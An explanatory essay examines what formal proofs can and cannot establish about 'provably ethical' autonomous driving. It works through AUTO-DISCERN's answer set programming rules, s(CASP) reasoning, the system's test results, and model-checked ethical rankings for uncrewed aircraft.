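# Provably ethical and explainable autonomous driving: what formal guarantees can and cannot establish

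## What a claim of provable ethics says and what a proof is

In an autonomous vehicle, a computer observes the road, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, with little or no help from a human. Developers have relied mainly on machine learning, so the car's behaviour comes from patterns a program has learned from recorded data. A smaller line of research uses machine learning to perceive the road but logical rules to choose the manoeuvre. People can read these rules and try to prove things about them. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) described a prototype of this kind and called it "explainable and provably ethical". They wrote that its decisions "will always be correct, provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct".

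The paper states no ethical property and contains no theorem. It argues that people can read the rules and every decision follows from them, so correct rules and correct inputs give correct decisions. This is nearly true by definition if "correct rules" are rules that yield the right decision for every accurate description of a scene. The difficulty is showing that the rules are correct in that sense. A proof might help, but only after someone has said what "right" means.

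### The part of the car that the claim covers

A driving system has three main parts. The perception part turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene (lanes, vehicles, pedestrians, the colour of a traffic light). The decision part selects a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lane. The control part converts the manoeuvre into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes.

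AUTO-DISCERN makes decisions using written rules, 35 of them in the 2021 catalogue, and the ethical claim covers only this decision-making. Kothawade and colleagues give control little attention, on the ground that a machine can easily carry out a decision. Perception is harder. In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) point out that perception comes first in any driving system and rests mostly on machine learning or statistics, so each component has only a nominal accuracy. They list as an open problem how to derive the accuracy of the whole system from the accuracies of its components. The inputs that Kothawade and colleagues assume to be correct therefore come from components that are sometimes wrong.

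A guarantee must also specify the conditions in which it applies. The operational design domain of a driving system is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as the mapped streets of one city when it isn't snowing. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within such limits, and they consider the restriction often a sound engineering choice. It also makes proofs easier, since a proof about a car that never drives in snow doesn't have to cover snow. Kothawade and colleagues aimed instead at Level 5 on the car industry's scale of automation, where the car drives everywhere without human intervention. Level 4 would have allowed them to limit the car to a defined area.

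### Model, specification and proof

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model of the system satisfies a stated property. It has three ingredients:

- M, the model: a precise description of the states the system can be in and how it moves between them.
- φ, the specification: the property, written in a formal language.
- A proof that M ⊨ φ, which reads "M satisfies φ".

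A proof about a system must account for its surroundings, so *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists a model of the environment, E, as a separate input alongside the system and the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing E out makes the assumptions explicit. Verification returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

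Take the requirement "never enter the junction on red". A toy model needs only the colour of the light and the position of the car, which is before the stop line, crossing it or beyond it. Time moves in steps. At each step the car reads the light and picks "stop" or "go", and a car that picks "go" is crossing the line at the next step. In temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually", the specification is

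φ = G ¬(crossing ∧ red)

where G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Suppose the light has only two colours and may change between any two steps, and the car's rule is to go on green and stop on red. This design violates φ, because the light can change after the car reads green and goes, so that the car crosses on red. We can repair the design by adding to E the assumption that green always gives way to amber for at least one step before red, and by making the car stop on amber as well. A car that sets off on green then crosses on green or amber, and a car that reads amber or red stays behind the line. Of the nine combinations of colour and position, "crossing on red" is therefore one that no run can reach, so M ⊨ φ, given E.

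That is a complete proof, but it assumes that the light never skips amber, that the car reads the lamp's colour correctly, and that a car that picks "stop" does stop before the line. Each of these assumptions could fail on a real street without any error in the proof.

AUTO-DISCERN contains a rule that blocks acceleration at a red light. Such a rule is part of M, but by itself it does not guarantee φ, because a car that is already moving can enter a junction without accelerating. A proof of φ would have to show that the rules together make the car brake in time.

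### Kinds of formal method

The toy proof was a small example of model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model and tests the property against all of them. The search is automatic and produces counterexamples. Its weakness is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, as Burgio and colleagues note. Engineers then have to simplify the model and may leave out something that matters.

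Theorem proving deduces a property φ from a logical description ψ_S of the system. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write this as ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A single proof can cover every speed and distance because it doesn't require enumerating states, but finding one usually takes more human effort.

Runtime monitoring, also known as runtime verification, checks the real system while it runs. A monitor can report that the car has just crossed on red, or that an assumption in E no longer holds, and it can sometimes block the offending action. On its own, monitoring establishes nothing about future runs, so it is not a formal guarantee in the sense above, but it complements one well. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers look for assumptions that a vehicle can check efficiently as it drives, so that it can detect when its guarantee has lapsed. Uncertain perception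 also makes monitoring harder. If the camera software reports a green light with ninety per cent confidence, a monitor that needs a true or false input cannot use that report directly.

Model checking is the most common method in practice. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. These papers mostly concern pieces of a robot or simplified models of one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) judged full formal verification of a complete, complex system unrealistic because of its learned components and its complexity, but held that properties of core parts can be proved. A rule-based decision module is the kind of part it meant.

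### A broken signal and an ambulance

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check first. A backlog of these requests caused delays that added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars halted and failed to cross, and others stopped in the middle of a junction while drivers swerved around them.

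All of this is compatible with φ, because a dark light is not red, but driving through a dark junction at full speed is compatible with φ too. The toy model has no state for a dark light, so its proof doesn't cover what a car does in front of one. Farrell and colleagues note more generally that operation outside the known assumptions can invalidate verification results.

If a signal is stuck on red, the proof still applies, but the car waits forever. In formal methods, φ is called a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and a car that never moves satisfies it. To rule out waiting forever, one can add a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that a waiting car eventually crosses. But if the light never changes, no car can satisfy both properties. Either E must include the assumption that every red light eventually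 turns green, in which case the proof does not cover a broken signal, or somebody must write an exception to φ and decide how long a car should wait before using it.

An ambulance with its siren on may come up behind a car waiting at a working red light. The car could let it through by edging over the line, but φ forbids that. In Britain, φ agrees with the official advice. *Be Blue Light Aware*, a guide from the English ambulance service SECAmb, quotes the Highway Code's instruction to let an emergency vehicle pass "while complying with all traffic signs", and tells drivers not to break the law to make way. A country that let drivers creep forward would need a different specification, as would a British engineer who thought the rule was a bad one. A model checker would confirm that the car meets either specification if the car's rules were written to satisfy it.

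### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) informally defines it as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation is checking that the specification expresses what people need or ought to want. The stuck light and the ambulance raise questions of validation, which a more rigorous proof of φ would not settle.

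Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work in which the two differed. They had programmed a smart home to apply the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. In the test case, the house was dark and on fire. The developers had given "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and they expected the house to switch on the lights and evacuate everyone. The house did not start the evacuation. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so a consequence with negative value was a means to the rescue, and the principle prohibited the plan.

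The software correctly applied the principle as its developers had formalised it. Dennis and Fisher doubt that approval by the people affected would have caught the problem, since each line of the description looks harmless and many readers would miss what the lines imply together. The developers could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher have since moved towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, rather than as a step towards the rescue. This changes the description of the facts but leaves the principle intact, which suggests that a modelling choice can greatly affect a system's moral judgements without anyone noticing.

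Formal tools can help validate a set of rules by checking it against scenarios in which everyone is sure of the answer, such as "if there is a fire, always evacuate". A failure is a sign that the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking properties of this kind. People still have to supply the scenarios, and the method helps least where they disagree about the answer.

### Four things "ethical" might mean

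What φ should contain depends on the sense of the word.

**Obeying the law.** The specification comes from the traffic code. This has the advantage of a public text that somebody has authority to change.

**Avoiding harm.** The specification limits physical danger. Seshia and colleagues consider it straightforward to specify that a car keeps a minimum distance from any object while it moves. However, keeping that distance is a proxy for avoiding harm, and it can be a poor one. Avoiding harm can also conflict with obeying the law. For example, obeying a traffic law could harm a patient by delaying an ambulance.

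**Following a stated moral theory.** Someone writes down principles and their order of priority, and the proof shows that the machine follows that order. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing under a policy in which harming people is worst, followed in order by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Model checking over every combination of available landing sites confirmed that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available. Such a proof can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy" (*Formal Raising*, 2026), but not that the policy itself is ethical.

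A driver with good judgment notices what matters in a situation, even if nobody listed it in advance, and gives it due weight. It is hard to see what property φ could express this. Charisi and colleagues say that systems built from a given theory lack what some might call common sense, or a sensibility for what happens in a world we cannot completely predict. Some philosophers doubt that rules could ever supply such a sensibility.

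Kothawade and colleagues never say which of these they mean. They drew their rules from driving manuals, existing datasets and their own knowledge of driving, which suggests some mixture of law and harm avoidance. Later work from the same group is more explicit: in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat a program as explicitly ethical when users have added constraints that force it to be ethical. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) extends AUTO-DISCERN's approach and connects the reasoning to a driving system. On the reading that Tudor and colleagues suggest, "provably ethical" means that the car provably keeps to whatever constraints someone has written. One could hope to prove that for a decision module, but it is a good deal less than most people would take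 the phrase to promise. The later sections test the claim part by part, beginning with how the rules choose an action.

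## How a logic program chooses a driving action

Kothawade and colleagues wrote AUTO-DISCERN's driving rules in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that handles default rules and exceptions. The programmer writes a program describing the problem, and a general-purpose solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions that the program supports. *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) introduces the method with Sudoku, where the programmer specifies what a finished grid must look like and the solver fills it in. In a driving program, the rules describe when each manoeuvre is acceptable, and the solver works out which ones are acceptable in the scene in front of the car.

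### Facts, rules and "not"

An ASP program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a statement that the program takes as true. A rule has a head and a body with the symbol `:-` between them, which one can read as "if". When everything in the body is true, the head is true as well. Here is a four-line program for a car that may meet an obstacle:

```
obstacle_ahead.
left_blocked :- car_on_left.
change_left  :- obstacle_ahead, not left_blocked.
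brake        :- obstacle_ahead, not change_left.
```

The first line is a fact. The second means that the left lane is blocked if there is a car in it. The third means that the car changes lane if there is an obstacle ahead and the left lane is not blocked. The fourth means that the car brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and it is not changing lane.

The word `not` stands for negation as failure. `not left_blocked` is true whenever the program cannot derive `left_blocked`, even without proof that the lane is empty. This lets a rule express a default with an exception. The third line means "when there is an obstacle ahead, change lane, unless the left lane is blocked".

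ASP also has a stronger negation, which programmers write with a minus sign. The statement `-car_on_left` is true only if some fact or rule establishes it. Tudor and colleagues explain that `not` means there is no evidence for a statement, while the minus sign means there is evidence that it is false. A cautious programmer could replace `not left_blocked` in the third line with `-car_on_left`, so that the car would change lane only if its sensors had reported that the lane was empty. Both versions are valid ASP, so the programmer has to decide how the car should treat missing information.

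### Stable models by hand

Without `not`, finding a program's conclusions is easy: start from the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears. With `not`, whether a rule applies depends on what the program fails to derive, and one doesn't know that until the derivation is finished. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, solved this in 1988 with a method of guessing and checking:

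1. Guess a set M of true statements.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains `not X` for some X in M.
3. Delete the remaining `not` expressions from the other rules.
4. Derive everything that follows from what is left. If the result is exactly M, then M is a stable model, also known as an answer set.

Take the guess M = {obstacle_ahead, change_left}. Step 2 removes the braking rule, because it contains `not change_left`. Step 3 removes `not left_blocked` from the lane-change rule. This leaves:

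```
obstacle_ahead.
left_blocked :- car_on_left.
change_left  :- obstacle_ahead.
```

We can derive only `obstacle_ahead` and `change_left` from these lines, since no line yields `car_on_left`. The result equals the guess, so M is stable and the car changes lane.

The guess {obstacle_ahead, brake} fails because both `not` expressions drop out in step 3, and the derivation then produces `change_left` as well as `brake`. The program has only one stable model. One can settle `left_blocked` first, then `change_left`, then `brake`, and Gelfond and Lifschitz show that a program whose negations form layers like this always has exactly one stable model.

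Adding a fifth line, the fact `car_on_left.`, changes the chosen action. The second line now yields `left_blocked`, so the old guess no longer works. The new guess is {obstacle_ahead, car_on_left, left_blocked, brake}. Step 2 deletes the lane-change rule, step 3 reduces the braking rule to `brake :- obstacle_ahead`, and the derivation returns exactly the guess, so the car brakes. The added fact has cancelled the conclusion `change_left`. In classical logic, extra premises never cancel a conclusion, so logicians call ASP's reasoning nonmonotonic. A driver reasons similarly when they notice a car in the mirror and drop the plan to move over.

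Some programs have several stable models. Consider these two rules, together with the fact `obstacle_ahead`:

```
swerve_left  :- obstacle_ahead, not swerve_right.
swerve_right :- obstacle_ahead, not swerve_left.
```

One stable model contains `swerve_left` and another contains `swerve_right`. Gelfond and Lifschitz remark that there is hardly any reasonable way to choose between the two models of a symmetric program like this. A car needs a single action, so its programmers have to break such ties.

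Other programs, such as the single rule `brake :- not brake.`, have no stable model. If `brake` is false, the rule makes it true. If `brake` is true, step 2 deletes the rule and nothing supports `brake`. ASP programmers use this effect to write constraints. A constraint is a rule with an empty head, such as `:- change_left, car_on_left.`, and it eliminates any stable model in which its body is true. If every candidate violates some constraint, the solver returns no answer. That result is useful for a Sudoku puzzle, where it means the puzzle has no solution, but it leaves a moving car without a chosen action.

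### Working backwards from a question

Practical driving rules contain variables. For example, `blocked(L) :- in_lane(O, L, D), D < 10.` means that any lane L is blocked if it contains an object O at a distance D of less than 10 metres. Most ASP solvers first ground the program, replacing each such rule with copies that have concrete values in place of the variables. With 3 lanes, 20 objects and distances in whole metres up to 100, this rule has 6,000 possible copies. If the distances are in centimetres, it has 600,000, and a rule that compared two objects at that precision would have 120 billion.

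Solvers can skip many copies that no fact could trigger, but *Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) warns that grounding may still produce prohibitively large programs. Grounding also needs a finite list of values for each variable, as *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) explains, so a programmer has to round distances and speeds.

The s(CASP) system avoids grounding. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding*, designed it to start from a question and work backwards through the rules that could answer it. Suppose we ask the original four-line program whether `change_left` holds. The search goes as follows:

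1. Only the third line has `change_left` as its head, so s(CASP) must establish `obstacle_ahead` and `not left_blocked`.
2. The first line supplies `obstacle_ahead`.
3. For `not left_blocked`, s(CASP) uses a dual rule, which it has generated in advance to describe when `left_blocked` fails. The only way to derive `left_blocked` is from `car_on_left`, so the dual rule requires `not car_on_left`.
4. No fact or rule yields `car_on_left`, so the query succeeds.

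The search does not evaluate the braking rule. Its result is a partial stable model, which lists only the statements that support the answer: `obstacle_ahead`, `change_left`, `not left_blocked` and `not car_on_left`. After each query, s(CASP) checks the answer against the program's constraints. It carries a numeric condition such as D < 10 through the search instead of listing the possible values of D. The steps of the search form the reasoning trace, a tree of the facts and rules the program used to reach its decision.

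Kothawade and colleagues credit s(CASP) with making AUTO-DISCERN possible. They object that grounding solvers can make programs exponentially larger, must compute a whole model, and give no justification for a conclusion. The first objection looks weaker in light of later work. Wei and AbdAlmageed's *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) reports a time of 2.46 milliseconds per frame for driving rules run on Clingo, a widely used grounding solver. Their program chooses from only nine actions and six target speeds, and it differs too much from AUTO-DISCERN for a fair speed comparison, but it shows that grounding can be fast enough for some driving decisions. The better argument for s(CASP) is that it produces the trace as it runs.

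### From a scene to a manoeuvre

Before AUTO-DISCERN, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020) used ASP in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* to interpret what cameras record, for instance to infer that a cyclist hidden behind a turning car is still there. Kothawade and colleagues wanted the logic to choose the manoeuvre as well.

AUTO-DISCERN takes two inputs for each moment T, identified by a frame number. One is a set of facts describing the scene: the car's speed and lane, the speed limit, the lanes, the signs and lights, and the surrounding objects with their positions and predicted paths. The other is an intent, a short-term goal from the navigation system such as "turn left" or "merge into the left lane". The program outputs an action, such as accelerate, brake, cruise, turn left or right, or change lanes to the left or right.

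The main rules share a pattern. With A for the action, one can write it as:

```
select_action(A, T) :- conditions(A, T), not neg_select_action(A, T).
```

The conditions are the default reasons for taking the action. The predicate `neg_select_action` collects the exceptions, the circumstances that make the action unsafe or impossible. Acceleration has three exceptions: the car is above the speed limit, its own lane is not clear for a distance of 10, or the light is red. The condition for a right turn is the intent to enter the right lane, and an exception is that the car's predicted path crosses another object's path. One of several possible reasons to change to the left lane is an object less than 20 ahead that is not a motor vehicle and that the car cannot drive over but can steer around. The exception to changing lanes is that the left lane is not clear.

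In this example, the road has three lanes, numbered from the left. At frame 7 the car is in lane 2, a wooden crate lies 15 metres ahead of it, and the scene description contains no object in lane 1. The query is whether the car may select `change_lane_left` at frame 7.

1. The conditions come first. A fact puts the car in lane 2, and another puts the crate in the same lane within 20 metres. Background rules classify a crate as something that the car can't drive over and can steer around. The default therefore applies.
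2. The rule then requires `not neg_select_action`, so s(CASP) looks for a way in which the exception could fail. The exception holds when the left lane is not clear, so it fails if the program can show that the lane is clear.
3. The lane counts as clear if there is no evidence that something blocks it. The facts contain no object in lane 1, so it is clear, the exception fails and the query succeeds.

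Suppose instead that the facts include a car in lane 1, 6 metres away. The car is evidence that the lane is not clear, so the exception holds and the query fails. The catalogue also has a rule to brake for an object in the same lane within stopping distance. If the crate is that close, the query for braking succeeds and braking becomes the available action.

Braking would also have passed in the first version of the scene. AUTO-DISCERN evaluates every action consistent with the intent and picks the best, so the car's response to the crate also depends on how the system ranks swerving against stopping.

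In the third step, the program concludes that the lane is clear because its facts include nothing in the lane, even though the exception seems to require proof. If the cameras miss a motorcycle, the facts are the same as if no motorcycle were there.

The published rules can also depend on one another. A second possible reason for changing to the left lane is the intent to stay in the leftmost lane, which still holds when the car is already there. The exception must then stop the car from steering off the road, and it does so only if the definition of a clear left lane fails when there is no left lane.

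### What the tests covered

Kothawade and colleagues first ran the rules they had coded from their 35-rule catalogue on scenarios they had devised, some of them difficult. If vehicles surround the car, it should brake. If an object suddenly enters its lane, the car should change lanes if possible and otherwise brake. If its lane ends, the car should slow down and give way before merging.

They then turned to KITTI, a public dataset of recordings from real roads. They annotated selected frames by hand, so a person and not a vision system supplied the facts. In one scene the program held the car back until the left lane was clear for a merge, and in another it waited for pedestrians before turning right. Kothawade and colleagues also report correct decisions in every case they tried in which a system based on machine learning had failed. For KITTI they measured how long the decisions took,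 on a laptop-class processor:

| Environment | Average per frame (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| City | 413 | 873 |
| Road | 285 | 635 |
| Residential | 127 | 657 |
| Campus | 106 | 469 |

The time depends mostly on the number of objects in the frame and the complexity of the action. It varies a lot even within a scene. The slowest (873 ms) and fastest (15 ms) of the 24 frames with individual times come from the same city scenario.

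The plan was to take one snapshot of the road each second, with about half the second for turning the image into facts and half for the decision. Six of those 24 frames took longer than half a second. A faster computer could fix that, but a second between snapshots is still long. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. If a child steps out just after a snapshot, almost a second passes before the next one, and up to another second before the decision is ready. The car may cover nearly 28 metres before the brakes receive a command. At that speed it covers 10 metres, the distance in the acceleration exception, in 0.7 seconds. That exception can't prevent a collision by itself, so the braking rule has to provide the protection.

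None of these tests was closed-loop. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the car and change what it encounters next. A recording continues in the same way whatever the program decides, so a lane change that would have forced another driver to brake does not affect the result. A recording also cannot show whether a long series of individually sensible decisions would get the car to its destination, or whether the car would keep switching between two lanes. Kothawade and colleagues left work with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for the future.

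### Later systems

The group later used recordings from the CARLA simulator to test a different kind of system. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logical rules to correct a vision system's mistakes about traffic lights and obstacles. Gopal Gupta is an author of both this paper and the one on AUTO-DISCERN. The newer paper states that AUTO-DISCERN was never evaluated in a simulator and that its evaluations were "ad hoc".

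It also judges the newer approach more viable for real cars, because that approach doesn't need a large set of rules covering every possible driving decision. The 2021 paper held that the number of commonsense rules people use in driving is not that large, but five years later the group seems less confident of that.

In June 2026, the same laboratory described a drone system that does choose actions in a closed loop. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) divides the rules in a similar way. One set suggests an action that would bring the drone closer to its goal, and another checks that the action is legal. If there is no suggestion, the program picks from the legal actions. The drone completed five kinds of task in a simulated city, such as delivering an object and spraying garden beds while keeping clear of people.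 In a separate test of the legality rules, the program correctly classified ten candidate actions in each of ten scenarios.

The logic took between 1.24 and 1.32 seconds per decision on average. Kimbrell and colleagues accept that this may be too slow for falling debris or for fast-moving vehicles, which are common on roads. The facts came directly from the simulator, so perception was perfect. The abstract nevertheless describes the decisions as "guaranteed to be correct and explainable" because they rest on commonsense reasoning. As with AUTO-DISCERN, "correct" can only mean correct according to the rules and the facts supplied.

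For cars, the best closed-loop evidence among these projects comes from a separate group, Wei and AbdAlmageed. In their system, a large language model generates three to six rules for the current scene, and Clingo resolves conflicts between them and outputs a decision. A neural network then uses that decision, along with other inputs, to draw the trajectory. The system successfully completed 21.82% of 220 simulated routes, against 18.11% for the better of two purely learned planners. The logic therefore appears to help, although most routes still ended in failure. The design also loses something AUTO-DISCERN was meant to offer, because the logical decision influences the trajectory without determining it. A proof about the rules would therefore not apply to the path the car follows.

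### What "provably ethical" rests on

The AUTO-DISCERN paper uses the phrase "provably ethical" twice, once after a remark about cross-checking the decisions of learned systems and once in the conclusion. It gives no definition or theorem in either place.

When a query succeeds in AUTO-DISCERN, s(CASP) has proved that the action follows from the facts and rules. In the crate example, it proves that the rules and the scene description support a lane change at frame 7. That proof covers one frame, whereas a formal guarantee would cover every scene that the model allows, such as "the program never selects a lane change while the facts place an object within 10 metres in the target lane". This guarantee would be well worth proving, but it would still be a property about collisions.

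The sample rules in the paper are all of this sort, covering lights, right of way, speed limits, obstacles and crossing paths. None of them involves weighing a risk to one person against a risk to another. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, the 2025 extension of the project, ties an ethical system to compliance with traffic laws, which describes the rules better than the grander phrase does.

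AUTO-DISCERN uses ASP without encoding an ethical theory, but ASP can express more explicitly moral content. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe programs that formalise Aristotelian rules and Kant's categorical imperative, and one that scores events by their good and bad consequences. They consider nonmonotonic logic a natural fit because people commonly understand ethical rules as defaults with exceptions. With such programs, one can at least name the theory the program is supposed to follow and ask whether it does.

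Kothawade and colleagues make a more modest argument that doesn't need a theorem. Anyone who can read the notation can inspect a rule, and an engineer who finds a mistake can correct it without collecting new data and retraining a network. Rules can be adapted to another country in the same way. Their catalogue permits a right turn at a crossroads with signals when the light is green. A programmer would add a rule to suit the many American states that allow a right turn on red after a full stop. Only the vision system would need retraining, and only if the signs looked different. With a learned planner, there would be no single place to check whether the car had picked up the new convention. This advantage is real whether or not the rules deserve to be called ethical.

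It is less clear how easy the adaptation would be. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes an encoding of the British rules in Prolog, an older logic programming language, that has 313 rules. This count is not directly comparable with 35, since some British rules repeat one another and others had to be split into two Prolog rules. However, the 313 rules only advise a car on which rules of the road currently apply. Another component must choose the action, and the program doesn't check whether the rules' recommendations conflict.

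Automatic translation could reduce the labour, but it is not yet reliable. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog. Their best method formalised 75 per cent of the rules correctly, compared with 60 per cent for a direct translation. Someone would still have to find the incorrectly formalised rules before a car could use the program.

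Correcting one rule can also change how other rules behave. Suppose an engineer decides that the four-line program should keep out of cycle lanes, and adds `left_blocked :- cycle_lane_on_left.` The car now keeps out of them, but it also brakes for every obstacle it meets beside a cycle lane, because the braking rule, which the engineer didn't edit, depends on `not change_left`. With a lorry close behind, braking may be the more dangerous choice. The connection is easy to spot in four lines, but someone reading a catalogue of 35 or 313 rules one at a time could easily miss it.

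## What can be proved about the decision rules

A proof can catch an interaction like the one between the cycle lane and the brakes, because it covers every scene that the model allows, however many rules take part. What it establishes depends on the statement someone sets out to prove. For a rule-based driving system, the main candidates run roughly from weak to strong:

1. The chosen action follows from the rules and the facts of one scene.
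2. In every scene, the rules allow at least one action and never two incompatible ones.
3. In every situation, the agent picks the option that its ethical ranking prefers.
4. The agent meets certain obligations, written in a logic that can express "ought".
5. A vehicle that obeys stated laws of motion never causes a certain kind of crash.

The order reflects how much of the world a proof has to model. Proving that an action follows from the rules requires only the program and a list of facts, while ruling out a crash requires speeds, braking ability and assumptions about other drivers. A stronger statement doesn't necessarily imply the weaker ones, since a car could provably avoid rear-end crashes and still ignore its ethical ranking.

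Every successful s(CASP) query proves the weakest of these statements for one frame. AUTO-DISCERN's published code is detailed enough that one can try to prove stronger statements by hand.

### Checking AUTO-DISCERN's printed rules

With shorter names and without the time variable, the rules that Kothawade and colleagues print for accelerating amount to this:

```
accelerate     :- acc_conditions, not neg_accelerate.
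neg_accelerate :- above_speed_limit.
neg_accelerate :- object_in_own_lane_within_10.
neg_accelerate :- red_light.
```

These lines imply that the program never selects acceleration at a red light, provided that the unprinted part of the program has no other rule for `accelerate`. Suppose a stable model contained both `red_light` and `accelerate`. By the last line, it would also contain `neg_accelerate`. But a statement can be in a stable model only if some rule supports it, and the only rule for `accelerate` requires `neg_accelerate` to be absent. So no such model exists for any scene, regardless of what `acc_conditions` contains.

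A more useful property would be that the program never selects acceleration when an object in the car's lane is within stopping distance. Proving this in the same way would require a line that derives `neg_accelerate` from such an object, but the third line does so only up to a distance of 10, assumed here to be in metres because the paper gives no unit. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, 7 during a half-second delay and 14 while braking at 7 m/s². With the same delay and braking, 10 metres is enough only up to about 32 km/h. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h within the speed limit, the light is green and an object lies 15 metres ahead, none of the three exceptions applies. The catalogue's braking rule does apply, but the paper gives that rule only in English.

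This fragment does not show whether the full AUTO-DISCERN program has the same problem. The paper omits the acceleration conditions, which may well require an empty road ahead, and the procedure that picks the best of several allowed actions, which may prefer braking to accelerating. The problem would also be easy to fix by replacing the 10 with a stopping distance calculated from the car's speed. The designers may have had this in mind, since the corresponding number is labelled "StopDist" in a reasoning trace that the paper prints for a lane change.

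Other printed rules can be checked for cases where no rule applies or where two rules conflict. When the car intends to merge left, a lane-change rule applies if the program can derive that the left lane is clear, and a braking rule applies if it can't. Exactly one of the two rules therefore applies in every scene where the car has this intent.

A car that intends to turn right may do so at a junction unless its predicted path crosses someone else's. But the printed braking condition holds whenever such a car is at a junction, whether or not any paths cross, so the conditions for turning and braking both hold when the way is clear. Unless the full program restricts braking further, the tie-break must select turning in this case, or the car would never leave the junction. With the object at 15 metres, it might have to select braking. A rule such as "when in doubt, brake" would not work in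 both cases, so a proof about the whole program would have to include the tie-break.

An ASP solver can search for such problems. The engineer adds rules that generate the possible combinations of scene facts, along with a constraint that discards every scene in which exactly one action passes. Each remaining stable model is a counterexample. If none remains, the property holds for every scene in the range the engineer specified.

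### Proving that an agent follows its ranking

These checks concern traffic rules and collisions. A proof about explicitly moral choices requires an agent that ranks some things as worse than others. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built such an agent and verified that it executes the plan it believes is the most ethical one available.

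It is a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Beliefs are statements the program currently stores as true, desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is working on. A programmer supplies plans of the form "when this happens and these beliefs hold, do that". Dennis, Fisher and colleagues explained in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of the work, that the designers treat these ordinary plans as ethical by default. The agent uses the ranking when no ordinary plan applies or the current one isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating.

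Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a worse violation. To compare two plans, the agent looks at the worst concern each one risks and prefers the plan whose worst concern has the lower rank. If these ranks are equal, the agent counts how many concerns of that rank each plan risks, and continues down the ranks until the counts differ.

One test case came from discussions with a former air force navigator and a private pilot. An uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport employee has wandered onto the right-hand side.

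| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, a person | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | A crewed aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, because the worst concern at risk there has rank 2.

The abridged program in the earlier paper lists the four ranks in reverse, from 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for hitting the crewed one. This is probably a mistake in the listing, since the prototype turned left. But an agent that used the printed ranks with the paper's definition would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed.

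The researchers verified the agent with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself along every possible path. This removes a common worry about model checking, that the model differs from the code. The engineers still have to represent the agent's surroundings, which they do by varying its inputs. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes three ways they did this for the aircraft.

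One search used plans with no names or content and checked that the agent always selected the least unethical plan, whatever combination of concerns the plans violated. With four concerns and three plans, there would be 4,096 combinations. Another search fixed the plans and their consequences and varied which plans were available. It showed that the aircraft lands on a road only when no field is free. The remaining search varied whether the plans succeeded and again checked that the aircraft always made the least unethical choice.

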